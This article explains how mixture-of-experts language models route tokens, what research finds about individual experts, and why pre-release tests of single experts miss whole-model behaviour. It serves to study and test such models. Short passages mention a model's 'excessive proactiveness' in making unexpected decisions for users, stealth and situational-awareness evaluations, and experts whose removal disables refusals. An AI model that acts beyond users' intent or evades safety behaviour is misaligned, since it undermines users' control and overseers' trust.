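# Emergent behaviour in mixture-of-experts language models and why testing before release can miss it

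## How a mixture-of-experts model works and how models are tested before release

In a mixture-of-experts language model, each layer contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token (a word or a piece of one). A small learned function, the router, scores the experts for each token and selects those with the highest scores. This design lets developers make a model larger without a proportional increase in computation per token. In a dense model, the older and simpler design, every token uses all the feed-forward parameters.

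*A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) traces the mixture-of-experts idea to 1991 work by Robert Jacobs and colleagues, in which each expert was an entire network. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues placed a layer of experts inside a language model and ran only the few highest-scoring experts for each input. Two Google systems, GShard and the Switch Transformer, then replaced feed-forward layers with expert layers in the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Since then "expert" has usually meant part of a layer.

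Developers must decide whether to release a mixture-of-experts model after seeing only a small fraction of what it will do. If they examine experts one at a time, they miss behaviour that arises only when experts work in combination, and even tests of the whole model can miss behaviour that is rare or that nobody thought to look for. Tests of dense models can miss rare or unexpected behaviour too, so a claim that experts and routers cause a problem needs a comparison with a dense model.

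### One token through one layer

In a transformer layer, attention lets tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. Each token reaches the feed-forward stage as a vector, the hidden state x, which already carries the relevant context. In Kimi K3, a large Chinese model from July 2026, x has 7,168 entries. A dense layer applies one feed-forward network to x, while an expert layer has several and first selects which to apply.

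Fedus and colleagues give the standard procedure. The router holds one learned vector per expert and takes its dot product with x, which yields a score hᵢ(x) for each expert i. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, pᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σ exp(hⱼ). The layer keeps the k experts with the highest values (top-k routing), runs only those, and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the k selected experts.

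Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its weight. In the version Fedus and colleagues describe, gᵢ equals pᵢ. Many later models renormalise the selected weights, dividing them by their sum so that they again add up to one.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and k is 2. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.37, and the softmax values are 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. Only experts 1 and 2 run for this token. Their renormalised weights are 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73 and 2.72 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.27, so the layer's output is 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₂(x). The model adds this to the hidden state and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and experts. *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (Deng, 2026) points out that expert 7 in one layer is unrelated to expert 7 in another. A token's route is the list of experts selected for it in each layer.

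The selection step is discontinuous. Suppose a slight change in the prompt raises expert 3's score and changes nothing else. While that score rises from 0.5 towards 1.0, the output stays the same. Once it passes 1.0, expert 3 replaces expert 2, and the output jumps to 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₃(x). The jump is 0.27 times the difference between E₃(x) and E₂(x), however small the final increase in the score. A dense feed-forward layer has no such jump because its output is a continuous function of its input. That function can still be steep, and dense networks can react sharply to tiny changes in input, so mixture-of-experts models are not necessarily more sensitive to them.

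A swap of this sort can change which experts later layers select, an effect called rerouting. The changed output enters the hidden state, from which later routers compute their scores. The damage from one swap depends on the weight of the expert that drops out. When sixteen experts share the work, their weights average one sixteenth, and the lowest-ranked expert usually has less than that. But a layer with hundreds of experts is likely to have several close to the cut-off, so swaps should happen more easily. Researchers would have to measure which effect is larger.

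### Load balancing and shared experts

Without constraints, a router may send most tokens to a few experts. The other experts then learn little, and since experts sit on different chips, some of the hardware sits idle while the rest is overloaded. Load balancing addresses this by spreading tokens across experts during training. The early method added a penalty to the training objective. In its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-AI instead relies mainly on a bias for each expert, adjusted during training in steps of 0.001 according to that expert's load. It also uses a very small penalty, with a weight of 0.0001, to guard against extreme imbalance within a single text.

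Kimi K3 uses a similar bias. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), an engineering paper on running K3's layers on graphics processors, the router selects the sixteen experts with the highest score plus bias, but computes their weights from the scores alone. In the example above, giving expert 3 a bias of 0.6 raises its total to 1.1, enough to displace expert 2. Its weight still comes from the raw score of 0.5, so the weights are now 0.82 for expert 1 and 0.18 for expert 3. The token is the same as before, but it now goes to expert 3 because that expert was underused during training. A token's route can therefore reflect load balancing as well as the token itself. Moonshot AI, which developed K3 and publishes as Kimi (2026), sets the allocation from the quantiles of the router's scores, a method it calls Quantile Balancing, and treats routing as a first-order difficulty at this scale.

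DeepSeek-V4 also has layers without learned selection. In its first three expert layers, a fixed hash function chooses each token's experts based only on which token it is. A given token therefore always goes to the same experts, whatever the surrounding text, so rerouting cannot begin or spread in those layers.

Many models add shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that shared experts can hold the knowledge all tokens need, so that the routed experts do not each have to store a copy. Shared experts are optional, and Qwen3-235B-A22B, an earlier model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has none. It selects eight of the 128 experts in each layer, and common abilities have to form among the routed experts.

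### Why an expert is not a separate part

Developers of a mixture-of-experts model don't specify what each expert should do, or build and check experts separately before adding them to the model. In *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) ask why the experts nevertheless come to differ. All experts have the same structure, draw their initial weights from the same distribution and undergo the same training, and the router at first spreads the data evenly. Differences between them appear only as training proceeds. In the simplified setting for which Chen and colleagues could prove results, the random initial weights determine which portion of the data each expert takes over, so a second training run with other random weights would divide the work differently. In full-size models, the experts' roles may overlap and need not match labels such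 as "Python" or "history".

In K3, each expert performs only part of the computation from hidden state to hidden state. *GC-MoE K3* describes a projection, shared by all routed experts in the layer, that first compresses the 7,168 entries to 3,584. The selected experts work on the compressed vector. The layer then adds up their weighted outputs, rescales the sum to a standard size, and expands it through a second shared projection. The rescaling matters when testing experts individually, because the same output from one expert counts for more or less depending on what the other fifteen produced. The simple sum in the layer equation therefore holds inside K3 only up to the rescaling.

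Experts and routers can also destabilize each other during training. While training its V4 models, DeepSeek-AI encountered repeated loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's training error. It traced them to abnormally large values in the expert layers, which the routing itself appeared to make worse. One of its two remedies, Anticipatory Routing, breaks this feedback by selecting experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters than the one used for the rest of the computation. The remedy worked, but the company acknowledges in *DeepSeek-V4* that it lacks a full theoretical explanation of why. The instability arose during training and does not show that the finished model misbehaves, but inspecting a single expert would probably not have revealed the interaction behind it.

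Some systems have separable experts. Fedus and colleagues mention an approach in which each expert is a complete language model, trained independently on its own domain and combined with others afterwards. DeepSeek-AI also uses "domain-specific experts" to mean whole models, which it trains separately for mathematics, coding and other fields and then distils into one. A tester could examine one of these complete models by itself, unlike an expert inside a layer.

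### How large current models are

Mixtral 8x7B, the open model that made the design widely known, has eight experts per layer and selects two for each token. According to Deng, it has about 47 billion parameters, about 13 billion of which are active for any one token. Current models have far more experts, and each is smaller. The figures for DeepSeek's two models come from its technical report, and those for K3 come from Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*. Alibaba Cloud gave the parameter counts for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B when it released the model in April 2026. The expert counts come from the developer's model card, which the repository *Qwen3.6 35B A3B GGUF* reproduces.

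| Model | Parameters, total | Active per token | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Layers with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 256 | 8 | 1 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 256 | 6 | 1 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 384 | 6 | 1 | 61 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 | 2 | 92 |

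K3 thus has 82,432 routed experts, and each token passes through 1,472 of them. Examining each expert individually would be laborious but possible, but there are too many combinations to examine. Choosing 2 experts out of 8 gives 28 possible pairs. Choosing 6 out of 384, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does, gives about 4.3 trillion possible sets in a single layer, and choosing 16 out of 896, as K3 does, gives about 7 × 10³³. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, and training K3 on that many could use only a tiny fraction of its possible sets.

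The number of possible expert combinations is not evidence against experts in particular, because a dense layer also has far more possible patterns of activity than occur in training. If it contains ten thousand neurons that act roughly like switches, it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. Neural networks work only because they generalise from the patterns that occur in training to those that do not. If experts pose a special problem, the more likely source is the jump at the cut-off.

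The open developers publish these numbers because anyone with the weights could count the experts anyway. Developers of closed models disclose less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that the model is a sparse mixture of experts but gives neither its size nor its number of experts, and the company's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) refers the reader back to that card. Google DeepMind discloses more about Gemma 4 26B A4B, whose weights it releases. That model has about 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active, according to NVIDIA's *Gemma-4-26B-A4B-IT*. In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI declined to describe the model's architecture or size. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have published expert counts for a closed flagship model. Outsiders can therefore study routes only in open-weight models, and can only infer whether the findings apply to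 closed ones.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

Writers on language models use "emergent" for three different things, and arguments about one of them often get attached to another.

The best-known definition of emergence concerns scale. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 then scores about 0.1 per cent, one with probability 0.8 about 11 per cent, and one with probability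 0.95 about 60 per cent. The score seems to jump even though accuracy on each token has risen steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues did not dispute that larger models do more, only that the improvement was as sudden as the graphs suggested.

More recently, "emergent" has come to describe broad changes in a model's behaviour after narrow training, as when a model fine-tuned to write insecure code starts giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

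The oldest meaning of "emergent behaviour", from the study of complex systems, is behaviour that arises from interacting parts. This is the main subject here, and from now on the term means behaviour of the whole model that testing its parts separately would not have shown. It can occur in models of any size.

Chen and colleagues constructed an artificial classification problem simple enough to allow a proof. Its data fall into clusters, with misleading features as strong as the true ones. No single expert of the kind they studied, a two-layer convolutional network, can classify more than 87.5 per cent of cases correctly, and a simple average of such experts is no better. A router and several experts trained together reach nearly 100 per cent, with each expert handling the clusters that the router sends it. Someone who scored each expert separately on the full data would have underrated the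 whole model. Someone who knew which clusters each expert received could have tested it on those and seen how well it performed. The proof also does not rule out that a deeper dense network would solve the problem. It shows that a whole model can perform better than tests of its parts suggest, though in this case the difference is harmless.

### What developers do before release

Most tests treat the model as a unit, giving it text and examining the text it returns. The most common are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks are useful for comparing models but provide little information about their architecture. For example, Alibaba Cloud compared its mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with its dense model Qwen3.5-27B. The mixture-of-experts model scored 73.4 against 75.0 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs,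 and 86.0 against 85.5 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A reader could not tell from these scores which model contains a router. The scores also do not isolate the effect of the experts, because the models belong to different generations and the developer ran the comparison itself.

Average scores on familiar material can also overstate a model's quality. Fedus and colleagues reviewed models from 2021 and 2022 and found that expert models lost disproportionately more quality than dense ones when the text differed from the training data. Those expert models often had thousands of small experts per layer and far less training than current ones, so the weakness may not be as strong today. The finding is still a reason to test expert models on unfamiliar material and not rely on benchmark results alone.

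In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make the model do something it should not. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind used specialist teams from outside the group that developed the model, and widened their scope to issues beyond its strict policies. It also used automated red-teaming, in which software generates attacks at a scale that people cannot match. Automated audits go further, with one language model playing the user in many conversations and another scoring the transcripts. People still need to check such scores. When Google DeepMind's staff reviewed cases where Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do worse than its predecessor on automated safety tests, they judged them overwhelmingly to be false alarms or minor.

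Developers of the most capable models also test for specific dangers against thresholds fixed in advance. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older cybersecurity set but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. These results reached the company's alert threshold but not, in its judgement, the critical level. The model also solved 3 of 11 challenges on situational awareness (what a model can work out about its own circumstances) and 1 of 4 on stealth. All these evaluations test the whole model, and the model card lists none that examines an individual expert or a router.

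Developers can also test a model through staged access, in which they open it to a limited group or through a controlled service, watch what happens, and widen access later. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way over nine months in 2019. Moonshot offered K3 first through its own apps and programming interface and promised the full weights by 27 July 2026, though the reason it gave was technical coordination with the companies that would run the model. The order matters for open weights because a developer can correct or withdraw a hosted service but cannot recall weights that others have copied.

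Component-level testing would mean examining experts or routers one at a time and inferring from the results how the whole model will behave. Engineers routinely test parts such as pumps and circuit boards this way, checking each against its specification. An expert has no specification, so a tester can disable it or record which tokens it receives, but can't judge whether the result is correct. The tester would also need to justify separately any inference from the behaviour of one part to the behaviour of the whole model.

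Whole-model tests can miss unknown unknowns, which are behaviours that testers have neither observed nor thought to test for. If testers can describe a behaviour, even a rare one, they can write a scoring rule for it, and the remaining difficulty is how many samples they need. If they cannot describe it, the behaviour may appear in a larger sample without anyone counting it. For example, Moonshot lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations: when the user's intention is unclear, the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Moonshot attributes this to training on long and difficult tasks, which a dense model could also undergo. Testers can write a test for this tendency now that it has been described, but a benchmark that only checked whether the task was completed would have scored many of these decisions as successes.

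## What individual experts respond to

Nobody specifies what each expert does, so researchers have tried to infer it from the tokens the expert receives and from what it adds to the hidden state. The developers of Mixtral tried this in 2024 and saw no obvious link between the topic of a text and the experts that processed it. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde suggest in *RouterInterp* (2026) that such searches failed because they looked for a single subject per expert.

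### One subject or many

Ordinary text contains far more fine-grained topics, grammatical constructions and formats than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. Under what Lasy and colleagues call the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis, an expert handles related ones, such as anatomy, diseases and surgical procedures, all within medicine. Under the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, it handles unrelated ones. A tester could cover most of what a medical expert does by giving it medical text, but an expert that handles a dozen unrelated things would need a dozen tests, and the tester would have to know what all of those things are.

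To tell the hypotheses apart, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to pick out fine-grained features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands. Each feature usually responds to something a person can name, such as words for bruising or the names of electronic components.

The researchers studied two open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, which selects 4 of 32 experts in each layer, and OLMoE-1B-7B from the Allen Institute for AI, which selects 8 of 64. For each expert, they defined a margin, the gap between its score and the score it must beat to be selected. They estimated how much each feature contributes to that margin, and ranked the features by how much more they contribute on tokens the expert receives than on other tokens. They used the top 20 features to represent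 what the expert does. A language model then wrote a short description of each feature, and a clustering algorithm grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

If every expert had one coherent domain, its 20 features would all fall into 1 cluster. If the features landed at random in 50 equal-sized clusters, they would occupy about 16.6 clusters on average (50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰)). The measured averages were 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

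These averages are closer to random assignment than to a single domain, though both reference points are rather extreme. A medical expert with features in separate clusters for anatomy, drugs and surgery would count as 3, so a value above 1 does not rule out a coherent domain. Clusters also differ in size, so a random draw would probably occupy fewer than 16.6 of them. Even so, a single subject is unlikely to span eleven clusters. The counts come from one layer in each model, the deepest that Lasy and colleagues tested, and earlier layers could differ.

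According to their descriptions, individual experts can respond to odd mixtures of things. Expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, picked at random, responds to words for bruises and other injuries, code and mathematical notation, the endings of brand names, and diodes and resistors. Another expert responds to both preprocessor directives in C and herbs and spices.

Lasy and colleagues also repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources such as GitHub and PubMed. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. Most ratios were close to 1, although some experts had a ratio well above 1 for one source. The analysis can only detect domains that match the sources, so an expert for dates or quotations, which occur everywhere, would look unspecialised.

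An expert can also contribute to a recognisable function while doing other things. Other researchers have found experts that are active mostly on text in particular languages, and some whose removal stops the model from refusing requests. Lasy and colleagues point out that none of this work shows that the experts do nothing else.

### Why unrelated features might share an expert

Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why training would produce such mixtures, one of which is interference. An expert has limited capacity, and storing two features in the same neurons can make them hard to tell apart when both are present. Injuries and electronic components rarely come up together, so they can share neurons with little interference, whereas anatomy and surgery often come up together and would interfere with each other. The idea comes from research on dense networks, where single neurons also respond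 to several unrelated things.

The other reason is load balancing. Suppose a training batch holds only a few documents, all about medicine. A penalty for uneven load within the batch pushes the router to spread medical tokens over all the experts. The same happens to legal tokens in a batch about law, so every expert receives some of both.

This argument works only if developers compute the penalty over few documents at a time. OLMoE's full batches contain about 4 million tokens, enough to cover a great many subjects, and OpenAI has not published the batch size for gpt-oss-20b. But developers often compute the penalty on small portions of a batch, and *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) reports that OLMoE's developers did so. The argument may therefore apply to OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues worked with finished models and did not test either explanation directly. A direct test would require training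 the same model under different balancing rules and counting the clusters in each version.

### How well a description predicts an expert

Researchers could still describe a mixed expert by listing everything it responds to, and Lasy and colleagues built a method, RouterInterp, to do this. It takes the 45 most informative features for an expert and collects two sets of passages for each. The feature is active in both sets, but the expert runs only in the first. A language model compares the sets and writes a prose description of when the router selects the expert. A second language model then reads the description and 100 new passages, 15 in which the expert ran and 85 in which it did not, and judges whether the expert ran in each.

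The result is an F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the passages the scorer attributes to the expert are right) with recall (how many of the expert's passages the scorer finds). It averages 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, where 1 would be perfect. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, precision was 0.47 and recall 0.64, so more than half of the passages the scorer attributed to an expert were wrong, and it missed over a third of the right ones. Longer descriptions help only a little. Going from 25 features to 45 added about 90 tokens to each description and raised the score by about 0.03. The scorer does not seem to be the cause of the low scores, because when people judged 150 of the passages, they agreed with the scorer 86 per cent of the time and with each other 81 per cent.

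In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) report much better results on standard models, including OLMoE. They described each expert from the 20 passages in which it adds the largest vector to the hidden state. For most experts, a language model could then use the description to recognise the expert's passages with an F1 above 0.8. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, and another continues patent and legal text.

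Much of the difference comes from how the two groups tested their descriptions. Herbst and colleagues used ten passages from the expert and ten from others, so a scorer that always answered yes would already get 0.67. They also took the expert's passages from the moments when its output was strongest, whereas Lasy and colleagues took theirs from any text on which the expert ran. Lasy and colleagues then applied the method of Herbst and colleagues in their own, harder test:

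| Basis of the prediction | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp descriptions | 0.492 | 0.602 |
| Descriptions by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Always answering yes | 0.261 | 0.261 |

Herbst and colleagues' method produced descriptions so narrow for 19 per cent of OLMoE's experts that they scored exactly zero. The two groups' findings are compatible if an expert has one conspicuous function when its output is strongest and many lesser functions the rest of the time. A tester who relied on the conspicuous function would have a clear specification for only a small part of the expert's work.

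Herbst and colleagues also checked whether experts have the effects their descriptions imply. For 30 experts in OLMoE, they prepared sentences in which the expert should make a particular next word more likely. In most cases the expert ranked among the top eight contributors to that word in its layer. However, OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so any expert that runs is likely to rank in the top eight. The result therefore mainly confirms that the descriptions can predict when the router selects the expert.

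Their comparison with dense models is more informative. For each of 58 concepts, they looked for the single neuron that best detects it. Neurons inside experts did better than neurons in dense models with similar numbers of active parameters, and OLMoE's neurons even did better than those in a dense model from the same family with seven times as many. The method favours experts somewhat, because in most of the comparisons the expert models had many more neurons to search, and the test included only tokens that the router had already sent to the expert. Still, the result gives some reason to think that neurons in an expert are easier to label than neurons in a dense layer, though it doesn't show whether a whole expert has a single function.

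### What the router can tell apart

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the arithmetic of the router. If P is the matrix whose rows are the router's learned vectors, the scores for two hidden states x and x′ differ by P(x − x′). The size of this difference has an upper limit:

‖Px − Px′‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖x − x′‖

Here ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which P can stretch any vector. If two hidden states are close, their scores must be close too, so the router will usually select similar experts for them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick derive a tighter version that focuses on the directions in which a model's hidden states vary most. The guarantee covers only the scores, and the final selection can still change abruptly at the cut-off.

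Very different hidden states can lead to the same experts because the router discards information. With the dimensions of Kimi K3, the router's matrix P would turn a hidden state of 7,168 numbers into 896 scores. That leaves at least 6,272 independent directions in which the hidden state can change without affecting any score. Measurements in five open-weight models fit this account. Tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, while tokens with dissimilar hidden states had scores that ranged from nearly equal to far apart.

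So when mathematical text and news reports use different experts, it is because the model represents them differently, as a dense model also does. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that understanding what experts specialise in is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, which researchers have not achieved for dense models either. Two inputs can also share experts even when the model represents them quite differently, and this is the more awkward part of the result for a tester.

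Load balancing also affects which differences between tokens the router can detect. Suppose that each hidden state is the sum of a vector μ, common to all tokens, and a part that varies by token. If μ raised the scores of some experts more than others, it would do so for every token, and those experts would be overloaded. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove for a simplified balancing penalty that the router must learn to give all experts roughly the same score from μ, so that μ has no influence on the selection. If the penalty is computed over only a few documents, their tokens may have the subject in common, and the router would then learn to select experts without regard to it, much as Lasy and colleagues suppose.

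The evidence from real models is partial. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found signs of this suppression in gpt-oss-20b, which they list as trained with a balancing penalty, and none in Trinity-Mini, which balances its experts without such a penalty. The two models were also trained with different optimisers, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

### Prompts, answers and deep layers

Recording which experts run while a model reads a prompt may not show a tester which ones will produce the answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave Ling-mini, an open-weight chat model, pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as a request to explain the same concept in plain or in mathematical language. While the model read the prompts, expert use within each pair was nearly identical. Once it began to answer, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and routing on the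 prompt did not predict which would happen.

The experiment covers one model and a few kinds of prompt, but the limitation is probably general because the answer's tokens do not exist until the model generates them. Recordings of a dense model's internal activity during the prompt should have the same limitation.

Expert use can change with the way a text is written, even when the content stays the same. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick examined which experts did most of the processing as three mixture-of-experts models read solutions by 60 models to 30 problems from a mathematics competition. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60 per cent of these experts, about the same as one model's solutions to two different problems. Wording and style therefore seem to matter about as much as the problem being solved.

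In deep layers, unrelated inputs can share nearly all their experts. The clearest case is gpt-oss-20b, whose later layers used almost the same experts while reading a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, as they did for an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. The experts used for the two texts diverged as the model worked on an answer, and experts that had seemed dispensable on prompts turned out to matter for answers.

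Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the chat format causes the overlap. Answers from gpt-oss-20b open with the same few tokens whatever the question, and the last layers may already represent those tokens while the model is still reading. Consistent with this, the overlap shrank when they removed the chat format, and ERNIE-4.5, a model without a reasoning stage, did not show a comparable overlap. The other models they tested showed one only when the researchers repeated the input several times. The overlap can therefore occur in deep layers, but it is not a general property of them.

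Routing might still help flag unusual input. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed the tokens in 16 passages of web text and measured the router's confidence, meaning the highest softmax value it gives any expert, averaged over tokens. Confidence was lower on the scrambled passages than on the originals. They explain that training aligns the router's matrix P with the directions in which ordinary text varies, and scrambled text varies less along them, so the scores are more even.

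Scrambled text, however, is an extreme case of abnormal input, and 16 passages is a small sample. A dangerous request in fluent English might not lower the router's confidence. Researchers already use the same measure on the output probabilities of dense networks to detect unfamiliar input, so the router signal would be useful only if it detected cases that output probabilities miss.

### Models designed to have describable experts

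The findings so far concern models that were not trained to have describable experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min changed the training so that groups of experts would form around subjects. In their model, EMO, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens in a document and uses the result to pick a pool of experts. The router must then choose every token's experts from that pool, though different documents can have different pools. The pool size varies at random during training so that the model learns to work with groups of many sizes. The method needs no subject labels because it relies only on the fact that tokens from the same document usually belong to the same subject.

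Ordinary load balancing would work against these pools, because a penalty computed over a few documents pushes each document's tokens across many experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore computed the penalty over a much larger and more varied set of documents. That they had to do this supports, at least indirectly, the load-balancing argument of Lasy and colleagues.

EMO has 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active for each token. For comparison, Wang, Bhagia and Min trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. They then removed all but the experts most relevant to a subject and tested each model on MMLU and MMLU-Pro questions about that subject. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model lost about 10. With an eighth left, EMO lost about 3 and the standard model about 15. These are large losses for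 models of this size. Even with all its experts, the standard model scores only 42.4 per cent on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would score 25.

The added structure may reduce performance somewhat. With all experts available, EMO scored slightly below the standard model on four of five sets of tests, including GSM8K's school mathematics problems (12.0 against 13.9 per cent). Wang, Bhagia and Min treat the two models as equal overall. In a smaller experiment with 130 billion training tokens, both kinds of expert model clearly outperformed a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

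Wang, Bhagia and Min also found a difference in routing when they grouped tokens by the experts they used. EMO's groups were topics such as health, US politics, and film and book reviews, while the standard model's were categories such as prepositions and definite articles. A router therefore does not inevitably lead to mixed-up experts. But the evidence concerns groups of 16 or 32 experts per layer, and a group that can answer biology questions without the other experts may also do other things. Counting clusters as Lasy and colleagues did would show whether EMO's individual experts are any less mixed.

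Wang, Bhagia and Min fine-tuned a group of 32 experts from EMO by itself and then put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but it did not do as well as the group had done alone. Someone who had tested only the group would have overestimated the full model's performance, even though EMO was designed to have separable groups of experts.

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, simplified the experts. Each of their experts reads the hidden state along one direction and writes to it along one direction, whereas a standard expert combines many such pairs. They also changed the router, which places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and selects the four experts closest to each token in angle. Because each expert writes in only one direction, Ternovtsii and Bilak could work out which words it makes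 more likely. One expert raises the probability of "before", "after" and "prior", and another does the same for the names of European capitals.

The paper describes these experts as having a single meaning by construction, but its own inspection found that only about 15 per cent of the 8,192 experts were clear specialists. Another 8 per cent read one concept and wrote a different one, 12 per cent mostly handled common tokens and formatting fragments, and the remaining 65 per cent had several meanings to a moderate degree. An expert that writes in only one direction can still have several meanings, because the same direction can make unrelated words more likely.

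When an expert was clearly specialised, changing its use often had the expected effect. When Ternovtsii and Bilak shifted the routing towards the expert for time words, the probability of those words rose from 0.17 to 0.49. Blocking an expert for geographic words reduced the probability of those words by 23 per cent on relevant prompts. Blocking an expert for numbers had no effect, because the router rarely selected it on the test prompts. A correct description of what an expert writes is therefore of little use to a tester who does not know when the expert runs.

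The effects of steering towards two experts did not always add together either. Steering towards only the time-word expert raised the probability of time words by 567 per cent. The increase fell to 41 per cent when Ternovtsii and Bilak also steered towards a geographic expert in the same layer, but only to 513 per cent when the second expert was in a different layer. They attribute the interference to the steering method, which shifts the routing of every expert in the layer, rather than to overlap between the two experts' outputs.

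These models have 76 to 84 million parameters and were trained only on Wikipedia text. Ternovtsii and Bilak do not claim that the results hold for standard experts or larger models. EMO keeps the standard architecture and changes only the training, so its results seem more likely to carry over, though Kimi K3 is 200 times its size.

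## Why tests of single experts do not predict the whole model

Even a tester who knew exactly what every expert in a model does could not add up those descriptions to get the behaviour of the whole model, because each expert's output affects which experts run after it. Two changes that look harmless in separate tests can alter the answer when they occur together, because together they can change which experts run.

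### How two harmless changes combine

Suppose a late layer runs only one expert per token. Its router scores expert A at 1.0 and expert B at 0.5, so it selects A. Expert A adds 2 to the score of one answer, while B would subtract 1. A tester can make two changes in earlier layers, such as replacing one expert in each of two layers. Each change raises B's router score by 0.3 and has no other effect on the answer.

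| Changes made | Score of A | Score of B | Expert that runs | Contribution to the answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 | A | +2 |
| First only | 1.0 | 0.8 | A | +2 |
| Second only | 1.0 | 0.8 | A | +2 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.1 | B | −1 |

Together, the two changes lower the answer's score by 3. A tester who tries each one alone sees no effect and would expect none from the pair.

Separate tests can also overstate the joint effect of two changes. If each change raised B's score by 0.6, either one alone would make the router switch from A to B and lower the answer's score by 3 points. Adding the two results gives −6, but the router can switch from A to B only once, so the joint effect is still −3. If one change raised B's score by 0.6 and the other lowered it by 0.6, the separate results would add up to −3, but the two changes together would have no effect.

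Changes inside a dense model can also combine in ways that separate tests miss. But where the network responds smoothly, halving both changes cuts the extra effect from combining them to about a quarter. The effect of switching experts does not shrink in this way. If B had started at 0.75, two changes of 0.15 would have been enough for the router to select it (0.75 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 1.05), and the answer would still have lost the full 3 points.

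A change in a model's hidden state can affect routers in later layers even if it does not alter the router's scores in its own layer. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, split the hidden states of six models into the part that affects the router's scores and the part that does not. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the highest-scoring expert in the next layer. The classifiers were right about 65 to 75 per cent of the time when given the part that does not affect the current router's scores, against about 35 per cent when given the part that does. Ye and colleagues infer that experts transform the part that does not affect the current scores into information that the next router uses. A tester who checked only whether a change altered the scores in one layer would therefore miss much of what determines expert selection in the next.

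### Replacing experts in two current models

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how far the effects of such combinations differ from the sum of the individual experts' effects. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which both run eight routed experts per layer, on 158 multiple-choice questions: 56 from MMLU-Pro, 52 from SuperGPQA and 50 from Humanity's Last Exam.

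At the last token of each prompt, the researchers swapped one active expert for an inactive one in each of one, two or three chosen layers. The other layers selected their experts as usual. They recorded how each swap changed the gap in score between the reference answer and its strongest competitor.

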